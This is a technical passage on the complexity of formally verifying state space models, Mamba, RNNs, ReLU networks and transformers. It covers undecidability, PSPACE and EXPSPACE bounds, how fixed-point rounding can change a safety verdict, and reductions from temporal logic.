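Even if the conjecture is true, time-invariant models may be no easier to verify. A model is satisfiable if it accepts some word, and that word can contain a record of a computation that the model only has to check. The model that checks runs of a Minsky machine works this way, and all its gates are fixed. Replacing its two counters with one 0-or-1 counter for each memory cell of a computer with polynomial memory would appear to make the time-invariant problem PSPACE-hard as well.

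The bounds for gated SSMs also leave a gap between PSPACE and NEXPTIME. A program can run an SSM one token at a time and discard the earlier tokens, so it needs little memory if the hidden state stays small. But in exact arithmetic the state may grow. A layer that divides its old state by 4 at every step can add two binary digits each time, or two million digits after a million steps. There is no such gap for transformer encoders, which compare all positions of a text with one another, if their attention and position codes are sufficiently expressive. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that their bounded problem is NP-complete when the length limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete in binary.

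### The same difficulty in feed-forward networks

Verifying feed-forward ReLU networks is also NP-complete. These networks take inputs of fixed size, but each entry can be any real number. The reachability problem is to decide whether some input in one given region produces an output in another. Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a solver for this problem in *Reluplex* (2017) and argued that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

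The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The task is to make every variable true or false so that all the clauses come out true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes 1 − x for a negated variable. For a clause whose three parts have the values r1, r2 and r3, it computes

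1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3)

If all three values are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU unit gives 0 and the result is 1. The network then adds the results for all clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

Sälzer and Lange use the formula (X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3). The inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 make all three clauses true, so the network outputs 3. With 1, 0, 1, 0 the middle clause is false, so the output is 2.

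This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, whereas the input region of a ReLU verifier is typically a box such as all x between 0 and 1. If every input is 1/2, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network outputs the full number of clauses even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for each input x and a very small ε, and requiring a result between 0 and ε. As Sälzer and Lange point out, the result at x = 1/2 is 0, which the requirement allows. They use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 instead and require it to be exactly 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. A model that reads tokens needs no such device, because its inputs are discrete from the start.

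Sälzer and Lange also fit the construction into a single hidden layer with two ReLU units for each variable and one for each clause, or 11 units for the example. In a separate construction, they show that the problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

The proof that reachability is in NP also needed repair. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as evidence, but did not show that a suitable input with a reasonable number of digits exists whenever any suitable input does. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Given this list, each unit either passes its value on or outputs 0, so the network is linear and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time. Their argument also shows that this input can have polynomial size. Finding the right list is hard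 because n ReLU units have up to 2^n on/off patterns.

### Unrolling and repeated steps

If inputs have at most k steps, a ReLU recurrent network can be unrolled into a feed-forward network with k copies of its step. Each copy has the same weights and its own input, and passes its state to the next. A network with 100 ReLU units, unrolled for 100 steps, has 10,000 units and up to 2^10,000 on/off patterns, or about 10^3010. A limit written with 20 binary digits can require about a million copies. A time-invariant SSM unrolls in the same way. A gated SSM is harder to convert to a ReLU network because it multiplies its state by a gate, and ReLU networks cannot in general compute the product of two varying quantities exactly.

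The number of steps can make verification hard even if the network is very narrow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (*Iterated Narrow Networks*, 2026) apply one ReLU network of width 4 repeatedly to a point with four coordinates between 0 and 1. They ask whether some starting point in a given box reaches a target box within T steps. This problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if T is written in binary, and undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. Deciding whether every starting point leads to a stated region after a single pass is coNP-complete.

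These networks receive no input after the start, so the entire input must be encoded in the digits of the starting point. Two coordinates store the two halves of a Turing machine's tape as base-4 fractions with the digits 1 and 3, the encoding that Siegelmann and Sontag used, and one of them also stores the machine's state. A third coordinate is scratch space. The starting box also contains points with the digits 0 and 2, which do not represent any tape. A ReLU network cannot map every point in a box to a valid encoding unless it maps them all to the same one, because it computes a continuous function and there are gaps between the encodings. The fourth coordinate therefore becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit and never returns to 0, so the run cannot reach the target box, which contains only points where that coordinate is 0.

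This result does not close the gap for SSMs, which read a new token at every step but update their state linearly. The simulation also multiplies a coordinate by 4 whenever the tape moves, to bring up the next digit, whereas a Mamba-2 gate lies between 0 and 1 and cannot enlarge the state. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, neither NEXPTIME-complete when the limit is written in binary nor undecidable when there is no limit, but they have not proved it.

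## Fixing the numerical precision

Undecidability also depends on letting the number of bits per value grow. If every value has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, satisfiability is decidable even with no limit on input length, because the hidden state can take only finitely many values.

### A model with finitely many states

Suppose a model has L layers, each with a hidden state of d numbers stored in b bits each. The whole hidden state has L·d·b bits, so it can take at most 2^(Ldb) values. Its next value depends only on its current value and the next token, because the first layer updates its state using the token and each later layer updates its state using the output of the layer below. The model is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Recurrent networks are finite automata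 for the same reason. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that an RNN whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each is an automaton with 2^(kD) states.

In principle, a program can decide satisfiability by exploring this automaton. It starts from the initial state, computes the state that each token leads to, and repeats this from every new state until no new ones appear. The search always ends because there are finitely many states. If the output was never 1, the model accepts no input.

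The argument assumes that the same state and token always give the same result. With floating-point numbers, the result also depends on the order of the calculations, because (a + b) + c can round differently from a + (b + c). Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore assume one fixed order of evaluation in their claims about fixed precision. If an implementation adds the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, a proof for one order may not cover the others.

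### The small model after rounding

The small model h_t = 0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t, where each input is 0 or 1 and a violation occurs when the state reaches 2, is safe over the real numbers. Checking whether it is also safe on a computer requires specifying exactly how the computer rounds.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes a fixed-point format by its total number of bits b, its number of fractional bits f, a rounding rule and an overflow rule. The format contains the numbers n/2^f for whole numbers n from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. With six bits, three of them fractional, these are the multiples of 1/8 from −4 to 3.875. A common rounding rule, "ties to even", takes the nearest multiple of 1/2^f and, if two are equally near, the one with an even n. It is the default in the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point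 arithmetic.

On an input of ones, the model then behaves as follows:

| Step | Half the old state | After rounding | New state | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9375 |

At step 5, half the old state is 7.5/8, exactly midway between 7/8 and 8/8. Ties round to the even numerator, so the result is 1, and adding the input gives 2.0. The deployed model is therefore unsafe, although the same model is safe over the reals.

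More precision only delays the failure. With f fractional bits and the same rounding rule, the state reaches 2 at step f + 2. It also reaches 2 in the usual floating-point formats, at step 12 in 16-bit half precision, step 25 in 32-bit and step 54 in 64-bit.

Exploring the automaton shows that, starting from 0, the model can reach all 17 multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 2 and no other states. It can enter state 2 only from 1.875 with input 1. The shortest path from 0 to 2 takes five steps, so the shortest violating input is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

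A different rounding rule gives a different answer. If the computer always rounds down, the step from 1.875 leads back to 1.875, and the state never gets any higher. The verdict then also changes for the lower limit of 1.9, which the exact model does reach:

| Arithmetic | Does the state reach 2? | Does the state reach 1.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | no | yes, at step 5 |
| Three fractional bits, ties to even | yes, at step 5 | yes, at step 5 |
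| Three fractional bits, rounding down | no | no |

Rounding can make a safe model unsafe or an unsafe model safe, so a proof or counterexample over the reals may not hold for the rounded model.

The result also depends on how the computer handles overflow. With five bits instead of six, the largest number in the format is 1.875, so the state cannot reach 2. If the computer caps results that are too large, the state stays at 1.875, and if it lets them wrap around, 2.0 becomes −2.0. But if the check against the limit uses the same capped format, the limit also becomes 1.875, and the check reports a violation at step 4.

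Similar discrepancies occur in networks that nobody designed to show them. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) discuss two earlier findings in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that satisfies or violates its specification depending on the precision, and then observed the same effect in networks used in practice. Jia and Rinard took a network that was provably robust over the reals and found adversarial inputs for its floating-point version. Some solvers model the rounding exactly, but this makes them considerably slower.

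### How many states a small Mamba has

The 17 states of the small model can be listed on one line. Even a small Mamba with two blocks, 128 channels per block and 16 state values per channel has a hidden state of 2 × 128 × 16 = 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits, which allows 2^65,536 states, or about 10^19,728. At four bits each, there are still about 10^4,932 states. A standard Mamba block also stores the last few inputs of every channel for a short convolution, which raises the count further.

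The model may reach only a small fraction of these states, as the small model reaches 17 of the 64 in its format. But determining which states are reachable is the verification problem itself. Exploring them one by one is infeasible at this size unless the reachable set is tiny.

### The longest input that matters

Having finitely many states also limits the length of the shortest violating input. Let a_1 … a_n be any input that the model accepts, and let s_0, s_1, …, s_(n−1) be the hidden states before each symbol, covering all layers. If n is greater than 2^(Ldb), this list has more entries than there are possible states, so two of them must be equal, say s_i = s_j with i < j. If we delete the symbols a_(i+1) … a_j, the model processes the remaining symbols exactly as before, because s_i = s_j, and gives the same output.

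The model still accepts the shortened input, and the step can be repeated until no state occurs twice. This shortening never removes the last symbol, which the output network reads along with the last state. So if the model accepts anything, it accepts some input of at most 2^(Ldb) symbols. Alsmann and Lange prove this with the looser bound 2^(2Ldb).

In the small model with three fractional bits, the input 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 leads to a violation. Its first five symbols take the state through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and back to 0, because half of 0.125 lies midway between 0 and 0.125 and rounds to the even multiple of 0.125, which is 0. Removing these five symbols therefore leaves a shorter input, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, that still leads to the violation. This cut would be impossible over the reals, because halving a positive number never gives exactly 0.

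With a fixed precision, it is therefore enough to check inputs up to a known length instead of infinitely many. For the small Mamba that length is about 10^19,728 tokens, so testing every such input is impractical. The bound is more useful for designing an algorithm that needs little memory.

### Searching with little memory

Alsmann and Lange use the bound to show that satisfiability at a fixed bit-width is in PSPACE. Their algorithm guesses an input one symbol at a time, without storing it. After each guess, it computes the new hidden state and overwrites the old one, since later steps don't depend on how the automaton reached its current state. It counts the symbols and stops when the count passes the bound.

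The algorithm only needs to store the current state, the counter and some working space for a single step. For the small Mamba, the state takes 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, and a counter up to 2^65,536 takes another 8 kilobytes. This is tiny compared with the input the algorithm may be guessing.

A real computer cannot guess, but Savitch's theorem of 1970 shows how to replace guessing with a systematic search that uses moderately more memory. To check whether the model can get from state A to state B in at most 2^k steps, the program tries every state M as a midpoint and checks whether the model can get from A to M, and from M to B, in at most 2^(k−1) steps each. It splits each of these checks in the same way until only single steps are left, which it checks by trying every token. The program stores one midpoint for each level of splitting. There are L·d·b levels and each midpoint takes L·d·b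 bits, so the memory grows with the square of L·d·b.

For the small Mamba, the program stores 65,536 midpoints of 8 kilobytes each, or about half a gigabyte, which would fit on an ordinary phone. But it tries up to 2^65,536 midpoints at each of the 65,536 levels, so the number of steps in the worst case has more than a billion digits. Exploring the automaton directly would take far fewer steps, a number with about 20,000 digits, but the program would need to store every state it visits. Neither method is practical, even though the problem is in PSPACE.

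Proving safety is also in PSPACE, because one can run the systematic search to the end and swap the answers. Without a length limit, however, a violating input may be too long to write down, so it no longer serves as short evidence against the model.

### Temporal logic as a source of hard cases

Alsmann and Lange prove that, for gated SSMs, no easier class will do. They translate formulas of linear temporal logic on finite words into models. This logic describes the order in which things happen in a sequence. Its formulas have the following parts:

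- A symbol *a* is a formula. It holds at a position if the word has an *a* there.
- "Not φ" and "φ and ψ" have their usual meanings.
- X φ ("next") holds at a position if there is a following position and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at a position if ψ holds there or somewhere later, and φ holds at every position from here until then.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the word's first position. For example, over the alphabet a, b, c, the words b and aab satisfy a U b. The word acb does not, because a c comes before the b, and neither does aaa, because it contains no b. "Always φ" is short for "not (true U not φ)".

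Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi showed in 2013 that deciding whether some finite word satisfies such a formula is PSPACE-complete. The problem is this hard because a formula can describe a computation. A block of m symbols can record the memory of a computer with m cells, with a mark on the cell where it is working, and a run is a sequence of these blocks. Each symbol depends only on the symbol in the same place one block earlier and on that symbol's two neighbours. A formula with about m nested X operators can express this rule, and "always" applies it to the whole run. The complete formula requires the word to start with the right block, follow the rule and reach a halting block. It has polynomial size, and some word satisfies it exactly when the computer halts.

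### Building the model, formula by formula

The translation gives each subformula its own coordinate, which is 1 at positions where the subformula holds and 0 elsewhere. Layers compute the smaller subformulas first, then the larger ones that contain them. The formula's operators depend on later symbols, but an SSM's state depends only on symbols it has already read, so the model reads the word backwards. Reversing the word does not affect satisfiability, since a satisfying word exists exactly when a reversed one does.

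Write u and v for the coordinates of φ and ψ at the current position. The layers work as follows:

| Formula | What the layer computes |
|---|---|
| the symbol a | copies the entry for a from the one-hot vector |
| not φ | 1 − u |
| φ and ψ | ReLU(u + v − 1) |
| X φ | h_t = h_(t-1)/4 + u, from which a ReLU network reads off the previous value of u |
| φ U ψ | h_t = u·h_(t-1) + v, with output min(1, h_t) |

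The layer for X is the memory layer from the undecidability proof. Because the model reads the word backwards, the value this layer stores belongs to the next position.

The layer for "until" uses the fact that φ U ψ holds at a position if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next position. In the recurrence, v switches the stored bit on, and u determines whether an earlier bit is kept. After the last symbol, the output network only has to check the coordinate of the whole formula.

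For a U b, the gate is 1 when the current symbol is a and 0 otherwise. The model reads aab in reverse, as b, a, a, and its successive states are 1, 1, 1, so it accepts. It reads acb as b, c, a, and its states are 1, 0, 0, so it rejects. The gate in this recurrence has to depend on the input, because the layer must keep its bit when it reads an a and clear it when it reads a c.

Alsmann and colleagues, in their paper on temporal logics, conjecture that a time-invariant SSM cannot express "until" in some other way at a fixed precision, but this is unproven. The simplest attempts fail. If the gate is always 1 and the layer subtracts 1 for every c, the result is right for acb. But the word bc satisfies a U b, and reading it backwards takes the state to −1 and then to 0 instead of 1. If b adds a larger amount, a longer row of c's still causes the error. With a constant gate below one half, the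 latest b or c always outweighs everything before it, but every a shrinks the stored value, and rounding to the nearest representable number soon turns it into 0. For time-invariant models, Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness, and only when the bit-width is part of the input.

### Six bits are enough

The construction needs only six bits per number, whatever the size of the formula. Most coordinates are 0 or 1, and six bits are enough for the memory layer, as in the undecidability proof.

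The layer for "until" needs more care. If φ and ψ both hold at every position, its state increases by 1 at each step and soon exceeds what six bits can represent. The output min(1, h_t) stays correct as long as the arithmetic caps large values, an assumption that Alsmann and colleagues state explicitly in their paper on temporal logics. If the arithmetic wrapped around, the state would eventually turn negative and the output would be wrong. Computing "φ and not ψ" in a separate layer first and using the result as the gate avoids the growth, because the state is then always 0 or 1.

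Vocabulary size also matters for the proof. Alsmann and Lange let each position carry any set of basic facts, so n facts give 2^n tokens. Using one symbol per position, as above, keeps the vocabulary small, and the logic is still just as hard.

Satisfiability for gated SSMs is PSPACE-complete at any constant width of at least six bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the same problem is harder for a simplified transformer, where it is EXPSPACE-complete.

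The construction also shows that the shortest violating input can be exponentially long, so the bound from the cutting argument cannot be improved to a polynomial one. Suppose the computer in the formula counts in binary on m cells from all zeros to all ones and then halts. Its run has at least 2^m blocks. The size of the corresponding model grows only polynomially with m, but its shortest accepted input has more than 2^m symbols. For m = 40, that is over a trillion symbols, in a model whose numbers have six bits each. Testing every input of up to a million symbols would miss the violation.

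### When the bit-width is part of the question

The bit-width can also be part of the input instead of a constant. If it is written in unary, the problem is still PSPACE-complete for gated SSMs. In binary, the hidden state may be exponentially larger than the description of the problem, so the same algorithm needs exponential memory, which puts the problem in EXPSPACE. The lower bound is still PSPACE-hardness, and Alsmann and Lange leave open whether this exponential gap can be closed. They note that writing a whole problem more compactly usually makes it exponentially harder, but here only the bit-width is compact, while the model is written out in full.

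The counters from the undecidability proof suggest that the problem may be that hard. A number with 2^n bits can encode the contents of 2^n memory cells, so a small model with a few such counters seems able to check the runs of a computer with exponential memory. The gap hardly matters for actual hardware, because its number formats seldom have more than 64 bits.

### Rounded feed-forward networks

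Henzinger and colleagues proved earlier that verifying feed-forward networks with rounding is PSPACE-hard. Their proof relies on numbers with extremely many bits, so it doesn't show that rounding by itself makes verification harder, although it is often read that way. In SSMs, the difficulty comes from extremely long inputs instead.

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every x there is a y with y ≠ x". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The network stores a variable's values in all cases as the bits of one number. Here x has two cases, so the numbers have two bits, and the network always outputs 01 for x, meaning 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The network's input is a table that gives y in each case. The specification requires the numbers for x and y to differ in every bit. The table 10 satisfies it, so the formula is true.

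If the formula is "there is a y such that for every x, y ≠ x", then y cannot depend on x, so the network allows only the tables 00 and 11. Each agrees with 01, the table of x, in one bit, so no input satisfies the specification and the formula is false.

A formula with k "for every" variables needs numbers with 2^k bits. The construction is still short because the bit-width, written in binary, takes only k + 1 digits. The specification must also include bitwise operations on whole numbers, which ordinary linear inequalities cannot express.

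Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the network, because satisfiability for their specification language alone is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues, in the paper on quantised settings, attribute it to the specification language, because the problem stays NP-complete with linear inequalities. The extra difficulty requires both, and it also requires the bit-width to be given in binary. If the network's weights are already stored in the rounded format, a wide format makes the network's description long. An input is then short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and verification is NP-complete for both kinds of specification. When the width is given separately in binary and the specifications are bitwise, Alsmann and colleagues show that verification is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers. For general floating-point numbers, they place it between PSPACE-hardness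 and NEXPTIME.

When each number has six bits, an input that makes a feed-forward network violate a property is short enough to serve as evidence of the violation, but for a gated SSM the shortest such input may be exponentially longer than the model's description.

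## How the architecture changes the difficulty

SSMs and RNNs have different worst cases from transformers. An SSM or RNN has to fit everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer keeps a vector for every position of the text, and its attention layers pass information between positions according to a score for each pair.

### The worst cases side by side

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a model accepts at least one input. The SSM rows come from Alsmann and Lange, and the transformer encoder row comes from Sälzer and colleagues. The last row comes from Bergsträßer and colleagues, who study a simplified transformer that attends to a single position at a time.

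| Model | No length limit, precision may grow | Length limit in unary | Length limit in binary | Fixed bit-width, no length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant SSM | Undecidable, even at logarithmic precision | NP-complete | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | In PSPACE; NP-hard if the bit-width is part of the input |
| Gated SSM | Undecidable, even at logarithmic precision | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-complete from six bits upwards |
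| RNN with ReLU | Undecidable in exact arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder that averages over tied positions | Undecidable, even at logarithmic precision | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | In NEXPTIME if position codes repeat; NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position codes |
| Transformer that attends to one position | EXPSPACE-complete | In NP | In NEXPTIME | EXPSPACE-complete |

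Two arguments give the fixed-width entry for RNNs. An RNN that stores D numbers of k bits has at most 2^(kD) states, so the low-memory search from the previous section works for it. Conversely, an Elman network can simulate a computer with m memory cells. Each cell gets one coordinate per possible symbol, which is 1 for the symbol in the cell and 0 for the others. A cell's next content depends on three old cells, and ReLU(u + v + w − 2) is 1 exactly when the coordinates u, v and w are all 1. One network step computes these values for every combination, and the next adds up those that lead to the same new symbol. The input tokens only advance the computation. Deciding whether such a computer ever halts is PSPACE-complete, and the simulation needs only a few bits per number.

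### What each kind of SSM can compute

Theorists often describe a model by its language, the set of words it accepts. Regular languages are those that a finite automaton can recognise. Star-free languages are the regular languages that can be described by regular expressions that may use "not" and "and" but not the star, which means "repeat any number of times". For example, the words with some a's followed by some b's form a star-free language, because the only rule is that no a comes after a b. The language (aa)*, whose words are made up of an even number of a's, is regular but not star-free. Linear temporal logic defines exactly the star-free languages.

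Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn showed in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) that SSMs can recognise all star-free languages, as well as some languages that require counting and some with nested structure of limited depth. Alsmann and colleagues then sorted SSMs by gate and precision:

| Gate | What fixed-width models can recognise |
|---|---|
| Diagonal, depends on the input | All star-free languages, but not (aa)* |
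| The same matrix at every step | Languages definable with "at the previous position", "at some earlier position" and the position's remainder after division by m |
| Each layer of one kind or the other | All regular languages that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise with and, or and not gates |
| Any matrix, depends on the input | All regular languages |

The last row is an earlier result by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal. In the first three rows, logarithmic precision lets a model count, so it can recognise strings of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers, which no finite automaton can do.

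Gated models cannot recognise (aa)*. When such a model reads the same symbol repeatedly, each coordinate in the first layer is multiplied by a fixed non-negative gate, added to a constant and rounded at every step. None of these operations reverses the order of two numbers, so the coordinate cannot rise at one step and fall at another. Since it has finitely many possible values, it must eventually stop changing. For example, on an input of ones, the small model with gate 0.5 and three fractional bits reaches 2 at step 5 and stays there. The next layer then receives a constant input and settles for the same reason, as does each layer above it. Beyond some length, the model therefore accepts either every word of a's or none, whereas (aa)* contains only those of even length. The proof requires non-negative gates, since a gate of −1 can make the state alternate between 1 and −1.

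A time-invariant model can recognise (aa)* because its matrix need not be diagonal. If the gate matrix swaps two coordinates, the state alternates between (1,0) and (0,1), which distinguishes odd positions from even ones.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that time-invariant and gated SSMs at logarithmic precision compute only functions in TC⁰, the class computable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to Mamba with a number of bits that grows polynomially with sequence length. Because the recurrence applies no non-linearity to the state, the state at step t is a sum over earlier positions, with each position's contribution multiplied by all later gates. Constant-depth majority circuits can add or multiply a long list of numbers, so they can compute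 all the states in parallel.

A Mamba with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot evaluate arbitrary Boolean formulas or compose a long list of permutations, if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class for circuits of logarithmic depth. Two models can both be in TC⁰ and still compute different functions, so Chen and colleagues' theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that Mamba has the same computational capabilities as a transformer.

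### The gap for time-invariant models

For a time-invariant SSM with fixed-width arithmetic, there is a gap between the known upper and lower bounds on the complexity of verification. The NP-hardness proof reduces from integer programming and sums up to d columns with entries up to m, which takes about log d + log m bits. The required width therefore grows with the problem, so Alsmann and Lange have no lower bound for a constant width such as six bits.

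The gap in verification difficulty between gated and non-gated layers is attributed to the gate. Only a gated layer lets the current token multiply the old state, and the PSPACE-hardness proof relies on this multiplication to clear a stored bit for the "until" operator.

Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that time-invariant models cannot express "until". In their simple test case, a model reads a word from left to right and has to tell whether the last symbol other than a was b or c. They suggest that models would probably struggle to distinguish words that repeat "c, n a's, b, n a's" many times from words that repeat "b, n a's, c, n a's", since these differ only in the order of their symbols. A proof is difficult because the coordinates of a time-invariant model can influence one another and rounded addition depends on the order of the terms.

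Even if the conjecture is true, verification may be no easier, because a hard instance need not contain "until". *Modal Fragments* (2026) cites a 1985 classification by Sistla and Clarke in which satisfiability of temporal logic on infinite words is already PSPACE-complete with only "next" and "eventually". The previous section's formula describing a computer's run on a finite word also needs only "next" and "always", and "always" is short for "not eventually not".

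A time-invariant model can check such a run directly. Each memory layer, with a gate of 1/4, recovers the symbol one position back. Stacking about m of these layers recovers the symbols from one block earlier, where each block records the computer's m memory cells. An output network compares each new symbol with the three that determine it and outputs an error if the new symbol does not follow from them. A last layer with a gate of 1 adds up the errors, and the model accepts if the total is 0 and the run has halted.

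No gate here depends on the input, and six bits are enough if the arithmetic caps large numbers, because a capped error total can never return to 0. Satisfiability would then be PSPACE-complete for time-invariant models too. If overflow wrapped around instead, enough errors would bring the total back to 0, and the argument would fail as it stands. Alsmann and colleagues provide the layers used in this argument but do not state its conclusion as a theorem.

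### How a small transformer counts so far

Bergsträßer and colleagues compare architectures by succinctness, meaning how small a description of a language can be. One class of models is exponentially more succinct than another if some family of languages has small models in the first class, but the smallest models in the second grow exponentially with the size of those in the first. A model's size is the number of bits needed to write it down. For example, temporal logic formulas and a restricted kind of finite automaton define the same languages, but for some short formulas, every equivalent automaton of that kind is exponentially larger.

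Their transformer uses unique hard attention. At each position, an attention layer scores the other positions, picks the one with the highest score and copies its vector. If several positions tie, it takes the leftmost or the rightmost, depending on the layer. A mask can restrict the choice to earlier positions.

To see how such a model can count, take a text made of blocks. Each block consists of an N-bit column number, a symbol for the content of one cell, and a separator. The column numbers run from 0 to 2^N − 1 and then start again, so the text lists a grid row by row, with 2^N cells in each row. The model has to compare each cell with the cell above it, which lies 2^N blocks back. The attention score for this is the number of bits on which two column numbers agree:

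score(i, j) = Σ_k [ P_k(i)·P_k(j) + (1 − P_k(i))·(1 − P_k(j)) ]

where P_k(i) is the k-th bit of the column number at position i. The score reaches its maximum, N, only if the column numbers are equal. With a mask that allows only earlier positions and ties going to the rightmost, the layer finds the latest earlier block in the same column, which is the cell directly above.

The transformer can therefore check a computation whose memory fills a whole row, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N. In the proof, the rows record the steps of a Turing machine that counts in binary on 2^N cells, so a complete run has at least 2^(2^N) rows. With N = 4, a row holds a 16-bit number, and counting through all its values takes at least 65,536 rows, or about 6.3 million symbols. With N = 10, a complete run has more than 10^308 rows. The transformer accepts only complete runs, so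 the length of its shortest accepted input is doubly exponential in N.

A fixed-precision RNN of similar size cannot match this. It has 2^(kD) states, so its shortest accepted input has at most about 2^(kD) symbols. To recognise the same language, it needs at least roughly 2^N bits of hidden state, which is about 137 gigabytes for N = 40. SSMs need as much because they too must store a whole row in the state, while the transformer can read it from the input.

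Emptiness, the question whether a model accepts nothing, is EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers. The lower bound follows from the same construction, because a grid with 2^N columns can record any computation that uses exponential memory. For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into a temporal logic formula of at most exponential size, which can be checked in memory polynomial in its length. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same language is also EXPSPACE-complete, whereas for deterministic automata it takes polynomial time.

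A small change to the attention rule can lower the complexity. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left, it selects the first match in the text instead of the latest, and the problem drops to NEXPTIME. The problem remains EXPSPACE-hard if ties go to the right. Whether transformers with softmax attention, which language models use, are equally succinct at a fixed precision is open.

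### Why two results on transformers differ

Sälzer and colleagues show that deciding whether a fixed-width transformer encoder accepts any word is in NEXPTIME, below the EXPSPACE-complete result, because they define attention differently. Tied positions share the weight equally, and the encoder's only information about position is a code that repeats every p steps. It has no mask and no tie-breaking rule, so it cannot pick out the latest match. So if the encoder accepts any word, it accepts one of at most exponential length, which a nondeterministic program can guess and check by running the model.

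Verifying the same encoder is undecidable if its position codes grow with the text. Sälzer and colleagues prove this with a tiling problem, in which coloured tiles fill a triangle of unlimited size and neighbours must match. The code for position i contains i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. From these, two layers compute the tile's row and column, and attention heads then find its neighbours. Logarithmic precision is enough for this proof, but the attention must ignore every position below the top score. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, Sälzer and others showed in 2026 that verification is also undecidable with softmax attention, even without position codes, if precision may grow.

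Attention to a single position copies one vector instead of adding up contributions from the whole text. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to show that every number in the computation fits into polynomially many bits, however long the input, so verification stays decidable in exact arithmetic.

### Weaker models are not easier to verify

A more expressive architecture is not always harder to verify. At a fixed width, RNNs can recognise every regular language, while transformers with unique hard attention can recognise only the star-free ones. Yet deciding whether a model accepts any input is PSPACE-complete for RNNs and EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, and EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-complete for gated SSMs, which recognise all star-free languages. Deterministic finite automata recognise the same languages as RNNs, but a simple graph search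 decides whether one accepts any input.

An architecture's expressive power is the range of languages it can recognize with models of any size. The cost of verifying a particular model depends on how compactly that model represents its language. Converting a transformer into an automaton makes the search trivial, but the automaton may be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

Circuit classes such as TC⁰ also don't indicate how hard a model is to verify, because they describe the computation needed to run it on one input. SSMs with logarithmic precision are in TC⁰, but whether such a model accepts any input at all is undecidable.

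### Hybrids and Mamba-3

Some models combine SSM layers with attention layers. If a class of these hybrids allows either kind of layer to be switched off, verifying it is at least as hard as verifying the harder kind alone. Verification is therefore EXPSPACE-hard at a fixed width for such a class if its attention layers can find the latest match.

At a fixed numeric width, verifying a hybrid of SSM and attention layers is EXPSPACE-complete if every attention layer looks only at earlier positions and copies one of them. A position can then search with only finitely many query vectors. A program reading the text from left to right can keep a table of the best match so far for each query vector and update it after every token. It needs only this table and the SSM's hidden state to continue. The table has exponentially many entries, so the low-memory search takes exponential space. For softmax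 attention, the table could hold running sums instead, but the result would only apply to hardware that adds the positions in that order. If the attention layers see only the last w tokens, the program can store those tokens' vectors, and the problem is in PSPACE again when w counts toward the model's size.

Mamba-3 raises a different question, because its gate rotates pairs of coordinates as well as shrinking them by the factor α_t. Lahoti and colleagues get these pairs from a complex-valued state, and the current token determines each pair's angle. Rotation allows the model to compute parity, that is, whether the number of 1s so far is odd:

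h_t = R(π·x_t)·h_(t−1)

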